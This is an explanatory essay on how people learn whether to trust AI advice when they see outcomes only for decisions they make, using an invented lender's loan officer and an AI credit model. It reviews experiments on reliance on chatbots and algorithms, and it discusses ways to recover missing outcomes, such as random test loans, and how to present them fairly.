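In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often people switched to its answer.

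In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students never saw it. The third randomly assigned 420 students to one condition or the other and, for some, replaced the conversation with a single line stating the assistant's answer.

| Last question and form of advice | Assistant's record | Adopted its answer, correct answers shown | Adopted its answer, correct answers never shown |
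|---|---|---|---|
| Question the participant was unsure about, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Question the participant was sure about, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Question the participant was sure about, one-line hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

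When people saw the correct answers, they relied much more on an assistant with a good record than on one with a bad record. Without the answers, the record made no significant difference. But a good record can still mislead a user in a particular case. In the third experiment, the last question was one the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. People who had learned to trust a good assistant accepted its wrong answer 67% of the time.

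Advice on a loan file resembles the one-line hints more than the conversations. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but the assistant's record seemed to affect people's reliance on both in much the same way. People apparently don't need to talk to an adviser to learn whether it is reliable, as long as they see results.

Participants who saw no answers could still sometimes recognise bad advice. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant adopted its view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But by the last question, this hadn't made them any warier of an assistant that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, people rated the always-right assistant as mistaken less often than the others, but they followed all three about equally.

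Trust in these experiments mostly began high and fell when people saw mistakes. An earlier study, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), also compared people who saw outcomes with people who didn't. On average, those who saw outcomes relied on the AI more over time, but less after its advice had harmed them. The group that didn't see outcomes showed neither trend.

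The feedback groups in both studies got results whether or not they had followed the advice, and the other groups got none. One-sided feedback, where users see results only when their final answer matches the assistant's, falls between the two. It would probably have taught Jones's participants most of what full feedback did about a bad assistant. The assistant agreed with their original answer in two of the first four conversations, and in the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant persuaded about 60% of those who initially disagreed with it. A participant with one-sided feedback would therefore have seen results for about three of the four conversations, all showing that the assistant was wrong. One-sided feedback becomes a problem when users reject most of the advice.

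### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

A user who never learns whether the AI was right can still check how often it agrees with her, which is a reasonable clue if her own opinion is any good. Suppose she is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and she and the AI make mistakes independently. An AI that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions, and one that is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%. The clue is stronger on questions she finds easy. If she is right about 95% of those and the AIs are as accurate as before, they will agree with her 86% and 68% of the time.

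In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), Lu and Yin found that participants who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them on cases they felt confident about. These participants never learned whether the advice they accepted or rejected was correct, so agreement was one of the few things they could go on. Once participants received overall figures on the model's performance, agreement affected their reliance differently.

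Agreement is a poor measure of an AI's accuracy when the user and the AI make the same mistakes. An AI that is right only 70% of the time can agree with a user on 90% of questions if it makes all of her mistakes and a few more. If she judged by agreement, she would rate it above an AI that is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested advisers like these in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), including some who shared the participant's bias, some with the opposite bias and some with none. Participants who learned the right answer after every trial trusted the adviser with the opposite bias most and the one who shared their bias least. An adviser with the opposite bias is useful because it tends to be right where the participant is wrong. Participants who never learned the right answer also trusted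 some advisers more than others, but in a very different pattern.

A difference in the available clues may explain why Jones's participants learned so little without being shown the answers, when people in some earlier studies had managed it. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung's participants trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if the answers both sides agree on tend to be right. Jones's experiments removed that clue by having the assistant agree with each participant exactly half the time, on questions where the participant had been wrong exactly half the time. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had people guess the dates of historical events with an adviser's help. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but a wrong yes-or-no answer is harder to recognize.

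If the loan officer at the invented lender judged the AI's advice by how often she agreed with it, she would be misled about which advice to trust. She follows 80% of its approvals and 80% of its denials, so the two would seem equally good, although the approvals are right nearly twice as often.

### Rejecting advice when nothing is hidden

People may not use the results of options they rejected, even when they can see them all. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, the player chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to stay or switch. The opponent's move then showed the player what each option would have brought.

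Players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their first choice. The table shows how often they rejected such advice again in the next round.

| What the player did in the previous round | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the advice | 79% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted the advice | 16% | 28% | 37% |

The better the result after players accepted advice, the less likely they were to reject it next time. Players who rejected advice were as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win, and less likely only after a loss. Some players reject more advice than others, which explains part of the difference between the rows. But the difference also appears when each player's rounds are compared with one another. After a player rejected advice and then won or drew, her odds of rejecting it next time were about 2.6 times her odds after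 accepting advice and drawing.

After a win, players ignored the result they were shown for the rejected advice, but after a loss, it mattered a lot. If they had lost and the rejected advice would have produced only a draw, their odds of rejecting advice again were still about 1.6 times the odds after accepting advice and drawing. If it would have won, the odds were about the same as after accepting and drawing.

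Players reliably reconsidered only when they lost and saw that the advice would have won. A loan officer never has this experience after refusing a loan the AI recommended. A refusal can't turn into a bad loan, so it probably feels to her like a draw at worst. If she behaved like these players, even learning that the applicant would have repaid might not make her reconsider unless the refusal also felt like a loss.

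The game isn't a fair test of whether people eventually learn from full feedback. Players who always followed the algorithm won 35.2% of rounds, compared with 30.8% without it, and their loss rate was about five percentage points lower. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that adds fewer than five points over 50 rounds, out of a possible 100, and luck can easily hide an advantage that small. The players also decided every few seconds, while a lender has longer to think. Still, players who rejected the most advice did worse than their opponents, and the gap between frequent and infrequent rejecters widened during the game.

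People may also come to prefer advice that is usually better over advice with a higher average payoff. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 participants repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds. Some advice favoured the option with the best average payoff, and some favoured the option that was better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer the adviser, human or algorithm, that reinforced their own leaning towards the option that was better most of the time. This often overturned their initial preference.

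Lending has the same structure. A loan to somebody with a 75% chance of repaying earns 1 three times out of four and loses 4 the other time, for an average loss of 0.25. A loan officer who judges advice by how often it works will like an AI that recommends such loans. An AI that advises against them saves the lender money, but if she follows its advice, she will never see the defaults it prevented. The lottery studies did not test one-sided feedback, though missing results would presumably make this problem worse.

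### How far the result about strangers carries over

None of these experiments with AI advice randomly assigned some people to see the outcome of every case and others to see outcomes only when they followed the advice. The best evidence on that comparison still comes from Fetchenhauer and Dunning. The strangers in their videos correspond to loan applicants, since lending to someone means trusting them to repay. So their result bears most directly on what a loan officer believes about the applicants the officer rejects.

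That belief largely determines how she judges the AI when they disagree. If the officer were as pessimistic as the participants, she would think that 52% of the 140 people she refused would have repaid, and that the AI was right in about 91 of the 200 disagreements, or 45%. If she instead estimated 71%, as people did when they saw every result, she would think the AI was right in 59% of the disagreements, closer to the true 68.5%. These figures only show how large the effect could be, since nobody has measured how loan officers estimate the repayment chances of people they refuse.

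Deciding whether to follow an AI may also feel different from deciding whether to trust a person. In the two earlier studies that Dunning and his co-authors describe, 64% and 56% of participants trusted their partner. Based on how likely they thought the partner was to return money and the odds they would accept in a lottery, only 30% should have. The researchers attribute the difference to a social norm, under which people feel they ought to trust others and are reluctant to insult them by doubting their character.

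The researchers also presented a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two players choose at the same time. In that game, 31% and 36% of participants took the cooperative risk, compared with 63% and 56% in the trust game. A separate group rated the trust game as similar to doing someone a favour and the prisoner's dilemma as more like gambling.

Few people probably worry that they will insult a credit model by rejecting its advice. If following that advice feels more like a bet than a favour, users may take fewer chances on the model than participants took on strangers, and so see fewer results. Over 56 decisions, taking the chance a third of the time instead of 60% of the time would reduce the number of results a person sees from about 34 to about 19. If so, one-sided feedback would do more harm with AI advice than it did with people.

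Other evidence points the opposite way. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a chatbot with human advisers and showed everyone the correct answers. People chose the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%, including conversations where the adviser backed their first answer. A perfect record also helped the chatbot more. People adopted its final answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference between them was not significant. Users who begin by following most of a chatbot's advice will see most of its results, even if they get feedback only on the advice they follow, and those results seem to influence them more than a human adviser's would.

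The effect of one-sided feedback, where people see outcomes only for the advice they follow, therefore depends on how willing they are to follow the AI at the start. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) tested over 1,100 crowdworkers and found that people take advice in two stages. They first decide whether to heed it, based on how well they think humans and AI systems do at the task. If they heed it, they use it in much the same way whether it came from a human or an AI. One-sided feedback would therefore do harm in the first stage, mainly to users who expect the AI to be worse than they are.

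An AI should be easier to judge than strangers in one respect, because the officer deals with the same AI every day, whereas each stranger is a new person. She sees 560 loans that she and the AI both approved, of which 90% are repaid. She might take this as evidence that the approvals she disagrees with are usually good too, or she might decide that the AI does well only when she agrees with it.

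## How can an organisation obtain the missing outcomes?

The 560 loans that the officer and the AI both approved can't show who is right when the two disagree. The lender also needs results for people the officer turned down. It can lend to some of them or look for evidence of how they did elsewhere. In some fields, an organisation can simulate what would have happened.

### Following the AI on a random share of overrides

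The most direct design is a lottery. When the officer refuses an applicant the AI recommended, the lender records her decision, and a computer then approves the loan anyway with a fixed probability, say 10%. The lender records the decision first because an officer who knew in advance which refusals would stand might decide those cases differently. Since chance alone picks the test loans, the borrowers are a random sample of these refused applicants, whatever she noticed in their interviews. The lottery therefore requires no assumptions about her hidden reasons, unlike estimates from existing records.

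*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a hiring experiment at a large company that had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the company followed the algorithm instead of its experienced screeners, so some people the screeners would have rejected got an interview. The interviewers didn't know who had chosen each candidate.

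Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates picked by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, and those the company hired were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. When Cowgill combined the two judgments to predict interview results, the algorithm's judgment received nearly all the weight. The test took only interviewers' time, but the results cover one job at one location.

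Cowgill also argues that inconsistent people run such tests by accident. The algorithm did best with candidates whom screeners usually rejected but occasionally let through, because those exceptions provided some outcomes to learn from. A company whose screeners consistently follow an algorithm loses these accidental tests, so it may need deliberate tests more after adopting AI than before.

Lenders have run lotteries too, though rarely. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that gave small loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. These customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the usual way. The ratio would be similar at the invented lender, where 21.5% of all applicants would default, compared with 11.9% of those the officer approves.

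A random sample can also show which estimates made without one are accurate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used randomly approved loans from the lender Monedo to check several ways of predicting the default rate among the people a credit model would accept. Estimates that ignored rejected applicants were typically off by 3.6 percentage points, and doubly robust estimates by 11.7. The paper's own method, which uses an existing credit score to guess the rejected applicants' outcomes, was off by 1.3.

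Monedo's approvals were fully automated, however, so its sample can't show whether a loan officer's overrides are any good. To test overrides, the lottery has to include applicants whom officers reject. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of someone who rejects an applicant because of a county court judgment after the scorecard has passed her. If the scorecard doesn't use court judgments, only loans to such applicants can show whether a judgment is a good reason to reject them.

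### What the test costs

Suppose the invented lender earns 100 on each repaid loan and loses 500 on each default. A loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 500/600, or 83.3%. Testing 10% of the 140 withholding overrides means making 14 loans. Because 85% of these applicants would repay, each test loan earns 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 500 = 10 on average, and the 14 loans earn about 140 in total.

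An officer who believes that half of the refused applicants in a test would default expects to lose 200 on each loan and 2,800 in total. Her mistaken belief makes the test that could correct it look too expensive. A lender that lets officers decide whether to test will therefore run the fewest tests where officers are most wrong about the people they refuse.

The lender could still lose money on the 14 loans. This happens if three or more of the borrowers default, and the chance of that is about one in three. The lender should not blame the officer for these defaults, since she advised against every loan.

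With 14 loans, the standard error of the repayment rate is about 9.5 percentage points. It would take well over a thousand loans to show that 85% is better than the break-even rate of 83.3%, but 14 are enough to test the officer's belief. If she were right, there would be only a 3% chance that 11 or more of the 14 would repay, compared with an 85% chance at the true rate. The test also replaces the worst-case range for how often the AI is right in the disagreements, 9% to 79%, with an estimate that is right on average and has a standard error of about 6.7 points.

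Testing the 240 people whom the officer and the AI both refused costs much more. Of these, 120 would repay and 120 would default, so each loan would lose 200 on average. Lending to 10% of them would lose 4,800, more than a quarter of the 17,600 the lender earns on its 620 ordinary loans. Lending to 1% would lose only 480 for every 1,000 applicants, but the lender would need 10,000 applicants to collect 24 results.

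### Testing only the uncertain cases

Limiting the lottery to applicants near the break-even point makes it cheaper. At these prices, the average return on a loan is 600p − 500, where p is the chance of repayment. If every applicant in the lottery has a chance of repayment within five percentage points of break-even, a test loan loses at most 30 on average. Some research funders, including the British Academy, use a similar lottery for grant applications that their assessors can't choose between, although their main purpose is fairness.

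But a score near the cut-off can still be reliable. If the lender has made 1,000 loans to one kind of applicant and 83% repaid, it has little left to learn about them. If it has made three loans to another kind and one borrower repaid, the estimate is far below the cut-off but could easily be wrong. A band around the AI's cut-off includes the first kind of applicant and leaves out the second, so mistakes in scores far from the cut-off stay hidden. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* describes an algorithm that instead calculates how uncertain each prediction is and uses that to decide when accepting a case is worth the risk.

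The lender could also ask officers to agree to each test. *SEL-BALD*, by Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, studies how to choose cases when a person may refuse, as when a doctor declines to order a biopsy. Their basic rule multiplies how much the model would learn from a result by the chance that the person will agree to get it. They also give some weight to requests that show what people tend to refuse.

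Suppose that asking costs 1 and a test costs 5, as in their experiments. Testing one kind of case would yield 10 units of information, but officers agree to only 5% of requests. Testing another kind would yield 4 units, and officers agree to half of requests. A hundred requests of the first kind cost 125 and yield 50 units, while a hundred of the second cost 350 and yield 200. The second kind yields more information per unit of cost, 0.57 units compared with 0.40.

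This saves the officers' time, but it directs the lender away from the applicants whom officers are surest about refusing. Those are the refusals the lender most needs to check if the officers are overconfident. A lottery that applies to every refusal avoids this problem.

### Starting lenient and tightening

An organisation can also learn by accepting more people at first and becoming stricter as results arrive. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, derives the best way to do this when all applicants look alike and their success rate is unknown. Wei assumes that the decision-maker sees outcomes only for accepted applicants and gives somewhat less weight to each later applicant.

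The best policy accepts people from a group when the group's estimated success rate is above a threshold that rises with the number of results seen. With few results, the true rate could be much higher than the estimate, and a good group will bring in profits for a long time. With many results, the estimate is probably about right, so the threshold approaches the ordinary break-even point.

For example, suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, so the lender breaks even if 80% of loans are repaid. The lender thinks every repayment rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and it values profit from each applicant at 99.5% of the same profit from the one before. It expects to lose 1.5 on the first loan, but lending until the first default is worth about 0.43 overall, because the group may keep repaying. If 50 of the first 100 borrowers had defaulted, the lender would still expect half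 of the next ones to default, but it should stop lending because the group's repayment rate would be very unlikely to exceed 80%.

Like the far-sighted lender that gave up after two defaults, this one may permanently reject a good group. Wei proves that a decision-maker who cares only about the average result over an unlimited future should always keep some chance of accepting people, because the losses from occasional tests become negligible when averaged over a long enough period.

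The invented lender could start by following the AI on all 140 disputed approvals, and let officers refuse a particular kind of applicant only after borrowers of that kind had defaulted too often. This would estimate the repayment rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. But Wei's model assumes that each loan's outcome is known before the next applicant arrives. If defaults take a year to appear, the lender makes lenient loans for a year before it can tighten its lending.

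### Apple tasting

Learning theorists have worked out how many mistakes to expect from this kind of testing. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced apple tasting, the problem of learning from one-sided feedback. Wrongly accepting an item and wrongly rejecting one both count as mistakes.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, summarise a general method that Helmbold and his co-authors published in 2000. It starts with a learner that is designed for full feedback and makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections. The method accepts every item this learner would accept. When the learner would reject an item, the method still accepts it with a small probability q.

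Over T items, these random tests cause at most about qT wrong acceptances. The learner makes about 1/q wrong rejections on average before a test reveals one and the learner corrects itself, for a total of at most M₋/q. Adding both to M₊ gives M₊ + qT + M₋/q. This sum is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which gives the published bound of M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) expected mistakes.

If M₊ and M₋ are both 4 and there are 10,000 items, the best q is 2%, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 404, or about 4% of the items. With a million items, the best q falls to 0.2%, and the bound is 4,004 mistakes, or about 0.4%. An organisation that makes many decisions can therefore test a smaller share of them and still find its mistakes.

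The difficulty depends on what the learner is looking for. Suppose exactly one kind of applicant in a very long list is bad. The learner can accept everybody until it meets that kind, and it makes one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, a learner with full feedback still makes only one mistake, but an apple taster has to keep testing kinds it would otherwise reject, and its mistakes grow with √T. Raman and colleagues prove that when one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, the number of mistakes must stay below a fixed limit, grow with √T, or grow in proportion to T, in which case the learner never really improves.

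No lending rule is always right, since two applicants with identical files may turn out differently. Raman and colleagues also cover this case, where the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best available rule. They prove that it can limit its extra mistakes, compared with that rule, to 3√(L·T·log T) over T decisions, where L measures how complicated the set of possible rules is. If L is 4, this allows about 1,800 extra mistakes over 10,000 decisions, or 18%, which is a weak guarantee. Over a million decisions it allows about 22,000, or roughly 2%.

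These results hold even if somebody chooses the cases to make learning as hard as possible, so they don't depend on next year's applicants resembling this year's. But they assume that every mistake is equally bad and that each outcome arrives immediately. They also limit only the total number of mistakes, so they don't protect any particular applicant. And they assume that the learner makes the decisions itself, so a lender gets the guarantee only if it takes some decisions away from the officer.

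The tests don't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if a learner that makes random choices can master a set of rules when one of them is perfect, a learner that makes no random choices can too. Its mistakes over T cases grow with √(T log T), slightly faster than with the random method. This could help an organisation that objects to deciding people's cases by lot. But the cases it accepted would no longer be a random sample, so it would be harder to use them to measure how good the AI is.

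### Smaller and reversible steps

A lender that finds a full test loan too risky can offer a smaller one. With a loan a fifth of the usual size, repayment earns 20 and default costs 100. The officer who expects half the borrowers to default would expect to lose 40 per loan instead of 200. The lender could make 70 small loans for the 2,800 she expected to lose on 14 full ones, which would reduce the standard error from 9.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Many microlenders start new borrowers with small loans and lend more after each repayment.

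Repaying a small loan doesn't show that someone would repay a large one, though, because somebody who can repay 200 may be unable to repay 1,000. People may also repay the small loan mainly to qualify for the larger one. A small loan also costs nearly as much to process as a large one. If processing costs 10, the average return on a small test loan falls from 2 to −8.

Organisations in other fields can also take a small first step before committing fully. An employer can offer a trial project or a short contract. A card issuer can hold a suspicious payment for an hour and ask the customer whether she made it, so an honest customer faces a short delay instead of a refusal. These steps work when the early part of an outcome is a good guide to the rest and the organisation can stop before much harm is done. They don't work for surgery, which can't be tried on a small scale.

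### Testing refused cases later

An organisation can sometimes still check whether the AI was right after a user rejects its recommendation. If a doctor declines a biopsy that the AI recommended, a scan or biopsy months later may show whether there was a cancer. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a large American study, offered biopsies at the end to men whose screening tests had been normal throughout. About 15% of those biopsied had prostate cancer, which doctors would ordinarily have had no reason to look for.

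The finding doesn't mean that all of those men should have had biopsies earlier, since many prostate cancers never cause harm. A later test can also find a cancer that wasn't there when the AI gave its advice, or miss an infection that has cleared up. If people choose whether to come back, those who do may be sicker or more worried. The organisation can reduce this bias by picking a random tenth of its refused cases and trying hard to reach all of them, instead of writing to everybody and analysing whoever replies.

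Passive follow-up, like the heart researchers' 30-day check on untested patients, is cheaper, but it detects only the missed cases that cause trouble soon.

Loans don't suit this design, because after a refusal there is no loan to check on a year later. The applicant's income and other debts at that time offer some evidence of whether they would have repaid, but the refusal may have changed both.

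### Records held elsewhere

A lender may be able to learn from a credit bureau whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. Suppose 80 of the 140 people the officer refused got similar loans elsewhere, and 70 of those 80 repaid. If the lender treats those results as outcomes of its own loans, the AI was right in at least 18 + 70 = 88 of the 200 disagreements and at most 148. This narrows the range from 9%–79% to 44%–74% without the lender risking any money.

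The range is valid only if these people would have handled the lender's own loan as they handled the other lender's. The other lender may have charged more interest, which makes default more likely, or required a guarantor, which makes it less likely. The outcomes for the 60 people who borrowed from nobody remain unknown, and these people are probably the worst risks. The lender also needs a legal basis for looking up people it has turned away.

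Kozodoi and colleagues tested a weaker version, using credit bureau scores in place of the missing outcomes. They trained credit models on Monedo's accepted applicants together with its rejected ones, whom they labelled using those scores, and checked the models on the randomly approved loans. Among the people these models would accept, 25.1% defaulted, compared with 23.9% for models trained only on accepted applicants. But a bureau score is itself a prediction, so real repayment records might still help.

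The worst method in that comparison counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter, and 31.4% of the people accepted by the models that used it would default. A loan officer makes the same assumption when she believes that everyone she refused would have defaulted.

Outside records are easiest to use when they cover nearly everybody and don't depend on the decision. A national cancer registry records a diagnosis whichever hospital makes it. Records of a rejected job candidate's later career are few and scattered, and her success at another company may be weak evidence of how she would have done at this one.

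### Replay, simulation and rejected code

When a human driver takes control from an automated driving system, nobody sees what the system would have done next. Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back into the software to find out when it would have braked or steered, then calculate the result. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published safety data that includes collisions from such simulations alongside real ones.

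Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a parked van 30 metres away when the driver takes over. If the software would have started braking at 6 metres per second squared half a second later, the car would have stopped in 26 metres, short of the van. If the software would have started one second later, the car would have needed 34 metres to stop and would have hit the van at nearly 7 metres per second. The override was unnecessary in the first case and prevented a crash in the second.

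The calculation is reliable here because the van doesn't move. A cyclist might have swerved, braked or carried on, depending partly on what the car did, so the simulation has to include a model of cyclists. If that model makes cyclists too careful, the software will look safer than it is. Errors also grow with each simulated second after the driver takes over, so replay works better for near-collisions than for choices whose effects unfold over minutes.

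Rejected code is easier still to test, because the company can run it in a separate copy of the program, with the same tests that it runs on the programmer's version. This takes some computing time and puts no customer at risk. The tests cover only what somebody thought to test, though, and a programmer may have rejected working code because it was hard to read or maintain. The comparison can also underrate the AI's suggestion, since the programmer might have accepted it and fixed it in a minute, while the company tests the unfixed version.

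Even in software, human attention can limit how much an organisation tests. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) studies the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before each job. Using an instruction provides evidence of whether it helps, but people notice a missing one only when its absence causes a failure. The researchers propose loading candidate instructions in batches, measuring the results and keeping the best set.

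A person has to approve each change, and replacing an instruction takes two changes, one to remove the old instruction and one to add the new one. A reviewer who approves ten changes a week can therefore test only five new instructions a week, so trying 200 candidates would take at least 40 weeks.

### Objections to testing on people

Running code in a separate copy raises no ethical problem, but lending money to somebody in order to study her does. The most basic objection is that the lender is using her as a test case. One reply is that the officer had refused her application, so the lottery gives her a 10% chance of a loan she wants and would otherwise not get.

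*Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) also argues that refusing people does moral harm that organisations tend to overlook. Someone a system wrongly distrusts loses the chance to show that she is trustworthy, and perhaps some of her incentive to be. These mistakes are also hard to notice. If the designers of a benefits system expect many claimants to be dishonest, a high rejection rate looks to them like proof that the system works.

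These replies don't cover the applicants who default. About two of the 14 test borrowers would, and they might face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. So the lender should keep test loans small, tell applicants that it makes some loans this way, and leave out anyone the officer refused because they clearly couldn't afford the repayments. Lending rules in the UK and the EU already require lenders to check that borrowers can afford a loan. The lender learns nothing about the applicants it leaves out, but the officer probably had a sound reason to refuse them.

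The objection is much stronger when a test could hurt somebody who never agreed to it. If a court released a random share of the defendants whom judges wanted to detain, some of them might commit violent crimes. A judge who has found that a defendant is dangerous can hardly let chance decide whether to release them. In Dane County, the researchers randomised only whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation, so the judge still decided every case. Comparing judges who release different shares of similar defendants also creates no new risk. Both designs give less information than random release would, but they seem to be about as much as a court could accept.

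Doctors generally accept random assignment only when experts are uncertain which option is better and patients have agreed to take part. Under this standard, a doctor could not withhold a treatment they believe a patient needs in order to find out whether the AI was right to advise against it. Researchers could, however, run a trial among patients about whom doctors disagree. An AI's disagreement with one doctor might create enough uncertainty for a trial if the AI had a good record on similar patients, but not if the doctor knew of an allergy that was missing from the AI's data.

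A test can also burden similar people unequally. If the AI is least certain about applicants with short credit histories, a lender that tests the uncertain cases will concentrate its test loans, and the resulting defaults, among young people and recent immigrants. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, so a selection method that correlates with those traits could be unlawful as well as unfair.

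Bechavod and Roth propose a check on this. After each round of decisions, a panel of people reviews the chance of approval that the system gave each applicant. A panel member objects if two applicants' chances differ by more than she thinks their differences justify, plus a small tolerance. The organisation chooses what share of the panel must object for a complaint to count. Suppose a member thinks two refused applicants are nearly identical and would tolerate a gap of five percentage points. She would object if one had a 10% chance of a test loan and the other had none, but not if both had a 10% chance. Bechavod and Roth prove that a system can learn from one-sided feedback and from the panel at the same time, and over many rounds do about as well as the best fair policy on both accuracy and fairness.

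Equal chances don't make the consequences equal, since a default does more damage to somebody with no savings. But no particular person has to bear the burden if what the organisation offers isn't scarce. Cowgill's company wanted to hire as many qualified engineers as it could find, so interviewing one person didn't take a place from another.

The table shows which designs seem defensible in different settings.

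| Setting | Random test of refusals | Other sources of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Small consumer loans | Acceptable with limits on loan size and a check on affordability | Other lenders' records |
| Job interviews | Acceptable, since a failed interview costs little | Trial projects |
| Blocked card payments | Acceptable if the issuer covers any fraud | Asking the customer |
| Biopsies | Only where doctors are uncertain and the patient consents | Later tests, cancer registries |
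| Release from custody | Very hard to justify | Comparing judges, randomising who sees the advice |
| Driver takeovers | Unacceptable on public roads | Replay and simulation |
| Rejected code | No objection | Running it in a separate copy |

Some outcomes cannot be obtained with any of these designs. No court will release murder suspects at random, and if every judge detains them, comparing judges won't reveal what they would have done if released. The court will have to decide how far to rely on an AI's advice about such people without ever learning whether it is good.

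## How should recovered outcomes be shown to the person who overrode the AI?

Once an organisation has recovered some missing outcomes, it has to decide which to show its users and in what form. The same results can lead a loan officer to override the AI more often or less often, depending on which cases the lender counts and whether it measures correct decisions or money.

### Two scoreboards

Suppose the lender could tell the officer how all 200 of her disagreements with the AI turned out. The table compares a scoreboard covering all 200 with one covering only the loans she made. The last column assumes, as before, that a repaid loan earns 100 and a default costs 500.

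| Disagreements counted | Officer right | AI right | Profit compared with following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 with a visible result (AI advised denial, she approved) | 42 (70%) | 18 (30%) | −4,800 |
| The 140 without one (AI advised approval, she refused) | 21 (15%) | 119 (85%) | −1,400 |
| All 200 | 63 (31.5%) | 137 (68.5%) | −6,200 |

The officer would reasonably conclude from the first row alone that she has better judgment than the AI and should override it more often. If she saw the last row, she would decide to follow the AI whenever they disagree, which would raise her correct decisions from 687 to 761 per 1,000 applicants.

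She could do better still by looking at the two kinds of override separately. If she accepted all the AI's approvals and kept overriding the same 60 denials, she would be right 785 times. She can't see from a single total for both kinds that she knows something useful about the applicants the AI would deny.

The advice changes again if the lender measures earnings instead of correct decisions. Of the people she approved against the AI's advice, 70% repaid, but the lender needs 83.3% to break even. Following the AI on everything would earn 23,800, compared with 17,600 now and 19,000 under the policy that gets the most decisions right. So the lender has to choose its measure before it designs the scoreboard. The 42 borrowers who repaid would presumably prefer that it count correct decisions, because the AI would have turned them down.

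### From 14 test loans to a scoreboard

A real lender might have results for only 14 randomly chosen test loans to people the officer refused. If 12 of them repaid, that would suggest about 120 of the 140 would have repaid, and that the AI was right in about 138 of the 200 disagreements. But the 95% confidence interval for the repayment rate runs from about 57% to 98%, so the AI may have been right in 98 to 155 of them. Even 98 is 49%, well above the 30% the officer sees now, so the lender can show her the range without weakening the main message.

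It could also show her an estimate for each refused applicant. The estimate should be a probability, because labeling all 140 as "would have repaid" would be wrong for 21 of them.

Real results can also mislead if they arrive one by one. There is a 39% chance that at least one of the first three test borrowers defaults, and an officer who already doubts the AI may then stop paying attention. If the lender reports all 14 results together, the chance that half or more have defaulted is only about 0.2%. Individual cases are still worth showing after the total, because the officer can reopen a file and look for what she missed.

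Timing matters for a similar reason. A borrower can default in the second month but can finish repaying only at the end of the loan. If the test loans run for a year, the officer might see one default and no completed repayments after six months. The lender can wait until every loan in the batch has run its term, or compare the test loans with ordinary loans of the same age. If the lender waits, the officer may forget why she refused somebody, so she should record her reason when she makes the decision.

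A scoreboard of disagreements also leaves out the 176 cases where the officer and the AI were both wrong. In 56 of them both approved a loan that defaulted, and in 120 both turned down a good applicant. An officer who always followed the AI would have no disagreements and so would seem never to make a mistake. Counting all 1,000 cases fixes this but makes the AI's advantage look small, with 76.1% correct against the officer's 68.7%, because the 800 agreements count equally for both. The lender probably needs to show both the disagreement score and the accuracy over all cases.

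### Experiments with summaries and comparisons

In experiments at the University of New South Wales, students judged whether dots were moving mainly left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easier images and little better than chance on harder ones. The researchers told them that an algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds, so the best strategy was to use it only for the harder images.

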